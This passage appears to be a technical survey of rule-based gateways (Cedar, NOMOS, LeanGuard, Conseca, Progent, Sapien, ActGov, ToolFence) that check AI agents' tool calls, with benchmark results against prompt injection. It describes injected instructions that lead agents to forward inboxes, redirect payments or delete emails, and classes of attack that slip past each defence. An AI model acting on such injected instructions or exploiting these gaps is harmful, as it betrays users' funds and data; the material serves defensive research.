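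Cedar is deliberately limited so that software can analyse its policies. A user can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the Cedar. AWS then checks that the draft refers to real tools and parameters. A second program, Cedar Analysis, turns the draft into a mathematical formula to find policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, such as an amount both below $100 and above $500. In the strictest mode that AWS's *Policy create and update* describes, AgentCore analyses a new policy together with all the existing ones, which can catch a permit that an older forbid makes useless. These checks can't catch a limit mistyped as $5,000 instead of $500, because a $5,000 limit is also logically consistent.

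### Conditions on state and on earlier calls

Many company rules depend on facts outside the call. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only if the fare allows it and the agent has already looked the booking up. To check the fare, the gateway has to read the booking's current state when the call arrives. To check for the earlier lookup, it has to keep a log of the agent's calls.

Standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request, so AWS added "temporal" policies, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes an example that allows a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. The same pattern would stop the support agent from refunding an order whose number it had made up, but it would not stop call C if the agent's search had returned both customers' orders.

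Temporal policies can also limit totals. Ten $480 refunds are each under the $500 cap, but a rule that adds up the refunds in a session would stop them at whatever total the shop chose.

These rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a rule might forbid a transfer if another one *completed* in the last minute. With *requested* in place of *completed*, each transfer's own request would trigger the rule, and the gateway would block every transfer.

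A policy that works when calls arrive one after another can fail when an agent sends several at once (InfoQ, 2026). In one of AWS's examples, each approval is good for a single transfer but counts as used only when a transfer completes. Two transfers sent together could therefore both pass on the same approval unless the gateway reserves it first.

The totals also apply only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the limit offers little protection against a determined caller. The harness should set the identifier where the model cannot change it, and the payment service should enforce any refund limit for the whole day because it handles refunds from every session. InfoQ reported that policy sets with temporal conditions also lose Cedar's formal analysis and that checks can take longer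 as the event log grows.

### From a written policy to rules

A company's rules are mostly in documents written for people, and somebody has to turn them into code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does most of this work automatically. Each NOMOS rule has an identifier, a type, the tools it covers, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either "forbidden", which blocks a call while the condition is true, or "precondition", which blocks a call until the condition is true. If a fact the condition depends on is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. Yu, Kim and Choi therefore prefer preconditions for anything that involves permission or confirmation.

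The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when…", using conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code compares each candidate with the tools' schemas, then repairs or rejects those that cannot work. A majority vote over the five runs removes unstable candidates.
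4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids calling the flight-change tool when the booking's cabin is basic economy.

The third pass turned out to be essential. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench and found these defects among the model's candidates:

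| Defect | Example | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | "Authenticate the user first" also blocks the two tools that authenticate users | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | Checking a flight's status needs the customer's approval | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument the tool does not have | An insurance condition is attached to the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 |
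| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | An authentication rule in an airline system with no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | A compensation rule applies to all calls | 11 | 2 |

NOMOS removed these and merged duplicates, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without the third pass, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work, and one of the retail rules would have blocked every conversation at the start. These checks are still needed with a larger model, since a frontier model's candidate rules had two of the same defects.

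Yu and colleagues then ran the compiled rules with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the compiled rules were not used to measure their own effect. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

The airline baseline depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the baseline is 36.8%, which still leaves a large difference. The agent also made only 116 changes with the rules in place, compared with 353 without them, because the gateway refused 226 attempts.

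The rules also worked against prompt injection. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its settings. The banking policy compiled into three rules, and the most important one allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. In 122 of the 288 attack runs, the agent still proposed the attacker's call, and the gateway blocked it every time. In 8 runs, however, the agent diverted an injected payment to somebody the user already knew, which the rules permitted.

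### LeanGuard: permits, requirements and forbids

NOMOS checks that each rule can function. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also prove that the program which evaluates the rules does so correctly. Their system uses Lean 4, a programming language in which authors can write a mathematical proof about a program and have a computer verify it. It has three types of rule. For the shop they might be:

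- a *permit*, which places a call in a class the agent may make, such as refunds by support agents;
- a *requirement*, which must also hold, such as that the customer owns the order;
- a *forbid*, which blocks the call whatever else is true, such as a refund on a gift card.

LeanGuard allows a call only if

(some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no check ended in an error).

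The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. Without it, a rule that allows refunds to customers who are not on a fraud list could approve a refund to someone on the list when the list fails to load.

Rules can also refer to the past with three operators: "previous" (a condition was true at the last relevant event), "once" (something happened earlier) and "since" (a condition has stayed true since an event). Each can be limited to a period or to one order, so looking up order 1042 does not count as looking up another order. LeanGuard records each permitted call before the tool runs, so two parallel calls cannot use the same single-use approval.

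The proof shows that the evaluator always gives the answer required by the rule language's mathematical definition, but not that the rules match the company's policy. For τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules and then corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. They formalized only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed data. With it they executed none, which follows from its design. The 33 is small next to the violation rates for NOMOS, probably because the researchers couldn't count missing confirmations when they replayed the unguarded runs. In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed, so the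 true number of unguarded violations was probably much higher.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard. When LeanGuard denied calls without giving a reason, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard.

### When a denial helps the agent succeed

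In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that checks increased task success on τ²-bench's airline tasks, even though checks can only remove options. The airline's tools leave much of the written policy unenforced, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking, get no error and report success when the database is now wrong and the task has failed. In their tests, 78% of the agent's failures were silent in this way.

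Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks that run before a tool changes anything. One uses the fare, timing, insurance and flight status to decide whether the customer may cancel. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A second test with 15 new attempts per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check denied at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

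Results from the other two systems help to show when this happens:

| Checks | Agent model | τ²-bench domain | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four checks | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Four checks | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Llama 3.3 70B | Airline | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| LeanGuard with reasons | Five Qwen models | Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% |
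| Separate retail checks | Not stated | Retail, 8 tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | Retail | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| LeanGuard with reasons | Five Qwen models | Retail | 73.9% | 66.0% |

Success rose in every airline row and fell in every retail row. Among the airline gains, the first NOMOS one could be chance, since each task was attempted only once, and the GPT-5.2 one comes from a single small test. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference between airline and retail to the tools. Many retail tools already reject forbidden calls with an error, so a second check adds little and can add mistakes. Most of the loss in their own retail test came from a bug in a check that blocked corrected calls. On a benchmark for multi-step tool calls, their check blocked nothing in 200 tasks because the agents' errors were not the kinds it checks for.

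Task success can stay the same while agents break fewer rules. In the retail runs without NOMOS, 52 of the 239 successful attempts broke a rule along the way, usually the confirmation rule. With NOMOS, 11 of the 229 successful attempts did.

The airline gains warrant caution because Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks. They also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Agents do not always recover after a check denies a call. In one task, the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five attempts.

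Speed is a clearer advantage. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with their own reimplementation of PolicyGuard, a system in which a judge model reads the whole conversation before each change. Task success did not differ significantly, but the average simulation took 21.3 seconds with NOMOS and 37.1 seconds, or 74% longer, with the judge model, which ran 347 times over 250 simulations. NOMOS took about 3 microseconds to evaluate its rules for each decision. A real gateway also has to receive the call and write a log, so the few milliseconds that AEGIS adds are a better guide to the total delay.

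### How fixed rules go wrong

The simplest failure is a missing rule. Of the 40 retail violations that got past NOMOS, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. Default denial exposes a forgotten tool, because the agent can't use it and somebody soon complains, but it doesn't expose a forgotten condition on a permitted tool. To find missing conditions, the shop needs a list of every clause in its policy with the rule that enforces it or the reason it has none.

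A rule can also be written incorrectly. AWS's refund example states a limit of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Cedar Analysis cannot detect this because both versions are valid rules. Test calls at $499.99, $500 and $500.01 would reveal the mismatch.

NOMOS had a larger error of the same kind. Its basic economy rule blocked every use of the flight-change tool, including cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. The hand-written rules used for scoring contained the same error, so when NOMOS was replayed over the unguarded runs, the two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls it refused. Yu and colleagues found the problem only after a judge model disagreed with some of the refusals and they rechecked the transcripts. When two sets of rules share a misreading, their agreement is very weak evidence that either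 is correct.

Replaying old transcripts is a good way to find such errors before customers do. For each rule and tool, NOMOS counts how many calls the rule would have refused in successful runs. In τ²-bench's telecom setting, the policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. That rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool that restores a suspended phone line would have refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment rule needed repair. AgentCore can run a similar check on live traffic in AWS's "log only" mode, which records a policy's decisions without blocking any calls.

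Even a correct rule fails if it relies on the model for its facts. If the model can set a field called "customer confirmed" to true, an injection can make it do so. NOMOS and LeanGuard both ignore such claims. Yu and colleagues added false statements to their banking attacks, such as a claim that the account holder had approved the payment, but the attacker still received nothing.

Users can also supply false facts. In one airline task, a customer lies to get a cancellation the policy does not allow. The checks read the booking from the database. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks and at most once without them.

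Confirmation is harder to check because the only evidence may be the conversation itself. NOMOS requires the user to have asked for a change, but for most tools it only looks for words such as "update" or "pay" in the user's messages. In eight AgentDojo runs with Llama, this check let the agent delete 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's instructions. LeanGuard is stricter, as each confirmation covers one exact call and can be used only once. However, its proof does not cover turning the conversation into a confirmation record. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model did this and sometimes got it wrong. A button outside the agent's control that shows the customer the exact refund would be more reliable.

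The last problem is that the gateway sometimes blocks legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues audited their checks and found that the cancellation check was right all 161 times it denied a call, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42 denials. Because a deterministic check makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is easy to find if somebody looks at the denials.

Clear reasons for a denial help the agent recover. With LeanGuard's hints, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents later completed 48 denied actions properly, up from 34. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a small correction to a denied call's arguments and prove that the policy would allow the corrected call. The search found a correction for 88 of the 252 denials that changing the arguments could fix, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search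 only on past denials, so nobody yet knows how agents would use the suggestions.

Sometimes a rule permits too little for the agent to do its job. Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only permissions on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, was the only area where success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

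NOMOS had a similar problem in AgentDojo's Slack setting. Its rules stopped every attack, but task success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, while in banking it fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%. The Slack tasks often require the agent to read something and then act on a name or web address it finds there, and the rules blocked any target the user had not named. Loosening them for everyone would allow the attacks again, because the attacker's targets also come from text the agent has read.

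## Rules derived from the user's request

NOMOS failed most of its ordinary Slack tasks because one set of rules had to cover all of them. The shop has the same problem, because a fixed rule treats a refund the same way whether an employee asked for it or only wanted a summary of the morning's tickets. The $500 limit caps the loss from a wrong refund, but it doesn't show whether anyone asked for the refund.

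The alternative is a task policy, a set of rules that a language model writes for one task when the request arrives and that ordinary code then enforces. Tiffany and colleagues argue that using one language model to write rules for another is not circular, because the two work under very different conditions. The policy writer reads the request and the tools' documentation but no emails or web pages, so an attacker has no way to reach it. It also only has to translate the request into rules, a short job that leaves less room for drift than a task of thirty steps.

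### Conseca: policies from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that derives its rules from the user's request. Its policy generator receives the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the generator writes a rule specifying whether the agent may use the tool in this task, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against these rules and returns the reason with any denial.

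In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting email because the request doesn't require it. The conditions are regular expressions, patterns that text must match, and these are easy to get slightly wrong. For example, if a pattern doesn't have to match the whole value, it will accept any longer value that contains a match. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language, with comparisons such as "equals" and "starts with", would avoid some of this complexity.

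Adding to the trusted context involves a trade-off between more precise rules and greater risk. If the developer lets the generator see a list of colleagues' addresses, it can limit Alice's replies to her own team instead of everyone at the company. But a stranger may have chosen text in an email address or file name, so each extra item gives an attacker another possible way in.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent did so even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca denied the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told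 the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of invented tasks, but they show that Conseca can allow a call under one request and deny the same call under another, which a fixed policy cannot do.

Conseca has two limits that later systems are designed to remove. It checks each call separately, so it can approve the same harmless email a thousand times. Its policy generator also does not receive the content the agent reads, so it cannot write a useful policy for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

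### Progent: changing the policy during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent gets more information. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Forbid rules and default denial work as they do in Cedar.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice, titled "TODOs for the week", requires. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes a second policy that adds the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a third policy restricts posts to that name. One of the recent messages then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

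The danger is that the model which updates the policy has to read the injection too. Progent therefore doesn't let that model add permissions by itself. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the user chose earlier. In the example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion, restricting it to one name is a narrowing, and adding the tool that sends email to strangers would be another expansion. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

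With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion in these tests, to imitate a careless user. This makes the results more impressive in one way, but they provide little evidence about the solver, because nothing it flagged was refused. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates.

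The solver's guarantee is also limited by the last policy someone approved. Suppose the support agent's first policy allows email to any address because the customer's address is still unknown. An injection in the ticket could cause the updating model to restrict email to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing. Withholding the email tool until the address is known would prevent this, as would a rule written in advance that requires the address to come from the order record.

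### Sapien: a policy for order 1042

Sapien takes the second approach. Its policies can refer to results that the agent has not yet obtained, so the generator can write them in advance. The generator receives only the request and the tool documentation, so data that the agent reads later can affect whether a call passes a check but cannot change the check itself.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences in regular expression notation, with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "either", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean that two sequences can interleave. The @ sign saves a call's arguments and result under a name. A predicate is a short Python function that tests one argument and can use anything the policy has saved.

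For the refund and receipt on order 1042, a policy in this style might be:

```
read_ticket* || (
  get_order(order_id="1042")@order
  . issue_refund(order_id="1042",
                 amount=PREDICATE(is_duplicate_charge))
  . send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_customer_address))
)

def is_duplicate_charge(amount):
    charges = order.result["charges"]
    return amount == 48.00 and charges.count(48.00) >= 2

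def is_customer_address(to):
    return to == order.result["customer_email"]
```

The agent may read the ticket at any time. Its other steps must be to look up order 1042, refund $48 if the order shows that charge twice, and then email the address on the order. The policy doesn't cover deleting the export, because that takes a server command and commands need separate checks.

Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Here is how it would handle calls A to C:

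| Proposed call | Progress so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: $48 on order 1042 | Nothing done | Deny, because the lookup must come first |
| Look up order 1042 | Nothing done | Allow |
| B: $4,800 on order 1042 | Order read | Deny, because the amount is not 48.00 |
| C: $48 on another customer's order | Order read | Deny, because the order number is not 1042 |
| A: $48 on order 1042 | Order read | Allow, if the order shows two $48 charges |
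| A again | Refund made | Deny, because only the email remains |

The fixed rules in the previous section needed a token for each ticket to stop call C, but this policy can stop it with a single numeric comparison. The last row is the repeated refund that passed the plain $500 rule. The policy would also stop call D, because the address in the ticket isn't the one on the order. It would not stop call E, because it places no condition on the body of the email.

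Parallel calls are a risk here too, because Sapien moves to the next state only after a call completes. Two copies of call A could both pass unless the gateway reserves the step.

Sometimes the automaton cannot determine which part of the task a call belongs to. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to forward an invoice from a firm called Acme and answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with an email search. When the agent makes its first search, Sapien keeps two possible histories, one for each job. When the agent later tries to forward a message, Sapien discards any history in which the saved search result was not Acme's invoice. It denies a call only if no remaining history permits it.

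Sapien also has two features for what a generator can't settle in advance. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy allows the agent to fetch that list and leaves a hole after that step. Once the agent has the list, Sapien fills the hole with a second policy generated from the list's contents. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a file, a predicate can send one yes-or-no question to a judge model. If an injection causes the judge to answer wrongly, the attacker gets past only that check, and the limits on tools, order and recipients still apply.

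The agent can read its policy from the start. When Sapien denies a call, it shows the agent which argument failed and the code of the failed test.

### How many attacks the policies rule out

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, each serving as both agent and policy writer. They used the worst-case test from the first section, in which an attacker already controls the agent. They also assumed that every judge model would answer "yes" and that any hole filled from text the attacker could edit would permit everything.

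To decide whether a policy blocked an attack, the researchers first checked whether the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed. Where AgentDojo supplied a known attack sequence, they replayed it against the policy. They then had Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a permitted route to the attacker's goal, and judged the remaining cases by hand. A few attacks counted as blocked may therefore have had a permitted route that a better search would have found.

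For comparison, the same models also wrote a plain allowlist for each task, naming the tools the agent may use without restricting their arguments. The table gives the share of attacks each method blocked.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon subset, allowlist | Toolathlon subset, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
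| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

The AgentDojo columns cover 949 attacks. The Toolathlon subset has only 40 attacks on 20 tasks, so its differences between models may be due to chance. The full set of 212 Toolathlon attacks was run only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sapien blocked 64.6% of them and the allowlist blocked 32.4%.

The allowlist scores high on AgentDojo largely because most of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) sorted the 629 pairs of task and attack in the original version and found 524 such attacks. Only 85 misuse the task's own tools. Tiffany and colleagues wrote their Toolathlon attacks to use the task's own tools and data, and the allowlist blocked only a third of them. The support agent's calls B and C are of this harder kind.

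The attacks that got past Sapien fall into three classes:

- **Attacks on meaning** made up 82.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the agent makes a permitted call with harmful content. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The class also includes attacks through a document whose instructions the user had told the agent to follow.
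- **Imprecise policies** accounted for 1.8% and 16%. Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter rule, but the generator wrote a looser one. For example, it often limited a change to the right directory or code repository and left the exact file open.
- **Open read access** accounted for the remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo. The generator tends to leave reading unrestricted so that the agent can explore, and one attacker's goal is simply to make the agent visit a particular web page.

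In AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks have the same goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence. This involves no tool call, so no gateway could have stopped these attacks.

### What the policies cost

Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the full Toolathlon set, the agent with Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted agent's success rate. In the 20-task subset, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, and the unrestricted agent succeeded in 45.

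Sapien did better than the allowlist on Toolathlon, even though Sapien's rules are tighter. An allowlist must grant a tool for the whole task or withhold it, and a cautious generator often withholds it. In one AgentDojo task with an emailed TODO list, the allowlist left out the email tool because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything. The list turned out to require a reply, so the task failed. Sapien had left a hole in its policy for that step, and the policy that filled it allowed email only to the list's sender.

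How often the agent recovered after a denial depended heavily on the benchmark. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent found an acceptable alternative within one retry 84% of the time. AgentDojo had 54 denials in 388 runs, but the agent followed only 17 of them with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked the one call needed to complete the task, such as a change to a scheduled payment. If the policy wrongly blocks that call, the agent has no other way to finish.

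Time is the larger drawback. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds writing the policy for each Toolathlon task, compared with 28 seconds for the allowlist. Filling a hole took a further 74 to 196 seconds, depending on the model. The checks took under a millisecond unless they used a judge model. Average time per Toolathlon task rose from 548 to 679 seconds, which may be tolerable for a job of that length. AgentDojo tasks are short, and writing the policy took about two thirds of their total time. An employee who wants one $48 refund is unlikely to wait a minute or more for the gateway to write its rules.

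Most refund tickets differ only in the order number and the amount, so a shop could have a person review one reusable policy template, then fill in those two values for each ticket. Tiffany and colleagues propose cached templates as future work and have not tested them. They also suggest that the agent could start on the first steps while the generator is still writing the rules for later steps.

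### ActGov and ToolFence: steps the request did not foresee

Sapien denies any step the generator didn't foresee, unless a gap in the policy allows it. Two other systems derive less from the request and examine unforeseen steps more closely.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracts a *task permission* from the user's request, which is the minimum set of tools and resources that the request needs. Most of its other rules are the same for every task, such as a ban on sending data to a destination that came from injected text. The gateway describes each proposed call by a short list of facts, such as whether it deletes something and whether an argument came from the user, a tool or the model itself. A language model supplies some of these facts, but code makes the decision. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of facts for which the rules would violate a stated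 safety property, and the developers repair the rules until it finds none.

When the agent proposes a recipient that the request did not name, ActGov checks the earlier steps. The recipient can pass if it came from a record that the task gave the agent reason to read. If its link to the task is weak, or the model made it up, the rules can require approval or escalate the decision. They deny any action outside the task permission.

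Li and colleagues' ToolFence extracts *capabilities* from the user's request. Each capability names a tool, its effect, the permitted source of every argument and how many times the agent may use it. For call A, the capability would allow one refund, with the order number and amount exactly as they appear in the request. An argument can also come from a named field in the result of a named tool, or be unrestricted if it has no bearing on authority. If the agent needs a capability that the request did not produce, ToolFence denies the call and sends a proposal to an isolated judge model. The judge has instructions to refuse if the agent invented a sensitive value, such as a recipient. If the judge approves, the agent must propose the call again, and code checks the actual arguments.

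| System | What it takes from the request | What happens to a step it did not foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Permitted tools, with a pattern for each argument | Denial, with the reason |
| Progent | Permitted tools, with conditions on arguments | A model proposes a wider policy, which needs approval |
| Sapien | Permitted sequences of calls, with tests on earlier results | Denial, unless the policy left a hole |
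| ActGov | The minimum tools and resources | Fixed rules allow it, deny it or call for approval |
| ToolFence | Tools, effects, argument sources and number of uses | A judge model decides whether to grant a new capability |

ToolFence's ablations measure how much these differences matter. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the full system let 5.1% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks while under attack. Without the checks on argument values, the attack success rate rose to 24.0%. Without the review of unforeseen steps, the attack success rate was 4.8%, but task completion fell to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. In this test, the argument checks were mainly responsible for stopping attacks, and the review helped the agent complete more of its tasks.

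The review is also a weak point. AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, spreads an attacker's instructions over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the job. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. This was the best result of any defence in the comparison, but the rate is still far too high for payments. Li and colleagues report that the judge can be led to grant overly broad capabilities.

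ActGov's main test compared it with Progent, both on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
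| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |

Progent completes more tasks when the request contains most of the information the agent needs. On AgentDyn it performs very poorly, and ActGov does much better. But the comparison is biased towards ActGov, because Zhang and colleagues had refined its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with GPT-5.5 and human reviewers, before testing on the other half. Task completion dropped to 10.0% when they moved the rules from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, and to 22.4% when they moved them from AgentDyn to AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in either case, mostly because the agent could do so little. A company with its own tools should expect to refine the rules on its own tasks in the same way before ActGov is of much use.

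### Vague requests

All these systems work best when the request is precise, but employees' requests are often vague. If somebody tells the support agent to "sort out this ticket", the request contains no order number, amount or recipient, so a task policy can do little more than list the tools the ticket might need.

Tiffany and colleagues accept that when a request has several reasonable readings, Sapien permits all of them. If a user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the agent may reply to either, which benefits an attacker who calls himself Bob. In their view, Sapien should keep the agent to what the user wrote and not guess what the user meant. They suggest that a later version could detect an ambiguous request and ask the user about it before writing the policy.

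That seems the right remedy, and a business can often apply it without new research. If the shop's ticket page has fields for the order and the maximum refund, the employee can enter the two most important values in a few seconds. The harness can then pass them directly to the gateway, so no model has to extract them from a sentence. Nobody can design such a form in advance for a personal assistant that handles anything from travel to tax, so questions will be harder to avoid there.

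### Policies that are too broad or too tight

Even with a clear request, the generator can write the wrong rule. Sapien's overly strict policies mostly came from the generator's guesses about data it had never seen. One required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a user's rent payment because the user had called it a standing order but the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Sometimes the generator left out a tool that the agent needed for reading data.

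Policies that are too broad are harder to notice, just as missing conditions are in a fixed policy. In one case the generator misspelled a parameter's name, so the condition applied to nothing and the real parameter was unrestricted. Tiffany and colleagues note that checking the policy against the tool's schema would catch this, just as NOMOS catches rules that read missing arguments. The generator also wrote a rule that correctly named the payment to change but allowed any new recipient, which a schema check can't catch.

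Their general reply is that current models already write fairly accurate policies and that better models will write better ones. The small loss of ordinary tasks supports the first claim. The second is plausible, though no model leads on both benchmarks in the table of blocked attacks. ActGov's experiments also suggest that the choice of model matters. In tests with less training data and no human review, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks under rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only 28.3% and 31.7% under rules from two weaker models. Attack success stayed below 1% with all three, so the weaker models tended to write rules that were too strict.

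Researchers disagree about how much a person should check the generated policies. Tiffany and colleagues aim for policies that nobody has to write or audit. Conseca can show the policy to the user for approval before the task starts, and Progent can require a person to review the first policy and each expansion of it. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes model-generated policies that control where an agent's data may flow. Its researchers corrected the first ten by hand, used a few as examples for the rest, and still expected some policies to be too strict and others too permissive.

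Reviewing templates is more realistic than asking an employee to read regular expressions for every ticket, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. One careful reading of a template covers thousands of refunds. ToolFence reuses approvals in a similar way. It stores the form of an approved capability without its values and checks the values in each new call. When Li and colleagues switched off this reuse, the number of judge calls per task doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 and attack success did not change.

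### Requests that delegate to a document

The hardest requests to handle are those that ask the agent to follow instructions in a document somebody else wrote. Conseca cannot handle them well because its policy generator doesn't have access to the document. Progent treats the new steps as an expansion of the agent's permissions and leaves the decision to whoever approves it. That person may have trouble telling a real instruction from an injected one because both are in the same document.

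Sapien's hole lets outside text into the policy generator. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the rule that made the generator safe, because a user who says "do the tasks on my TODO list" has given the list the same standing as the request itself. An attacker who can edit the list can add a task without using prompt injection. Without the hole, the policy would have to permit any call after the agent fetched the list.

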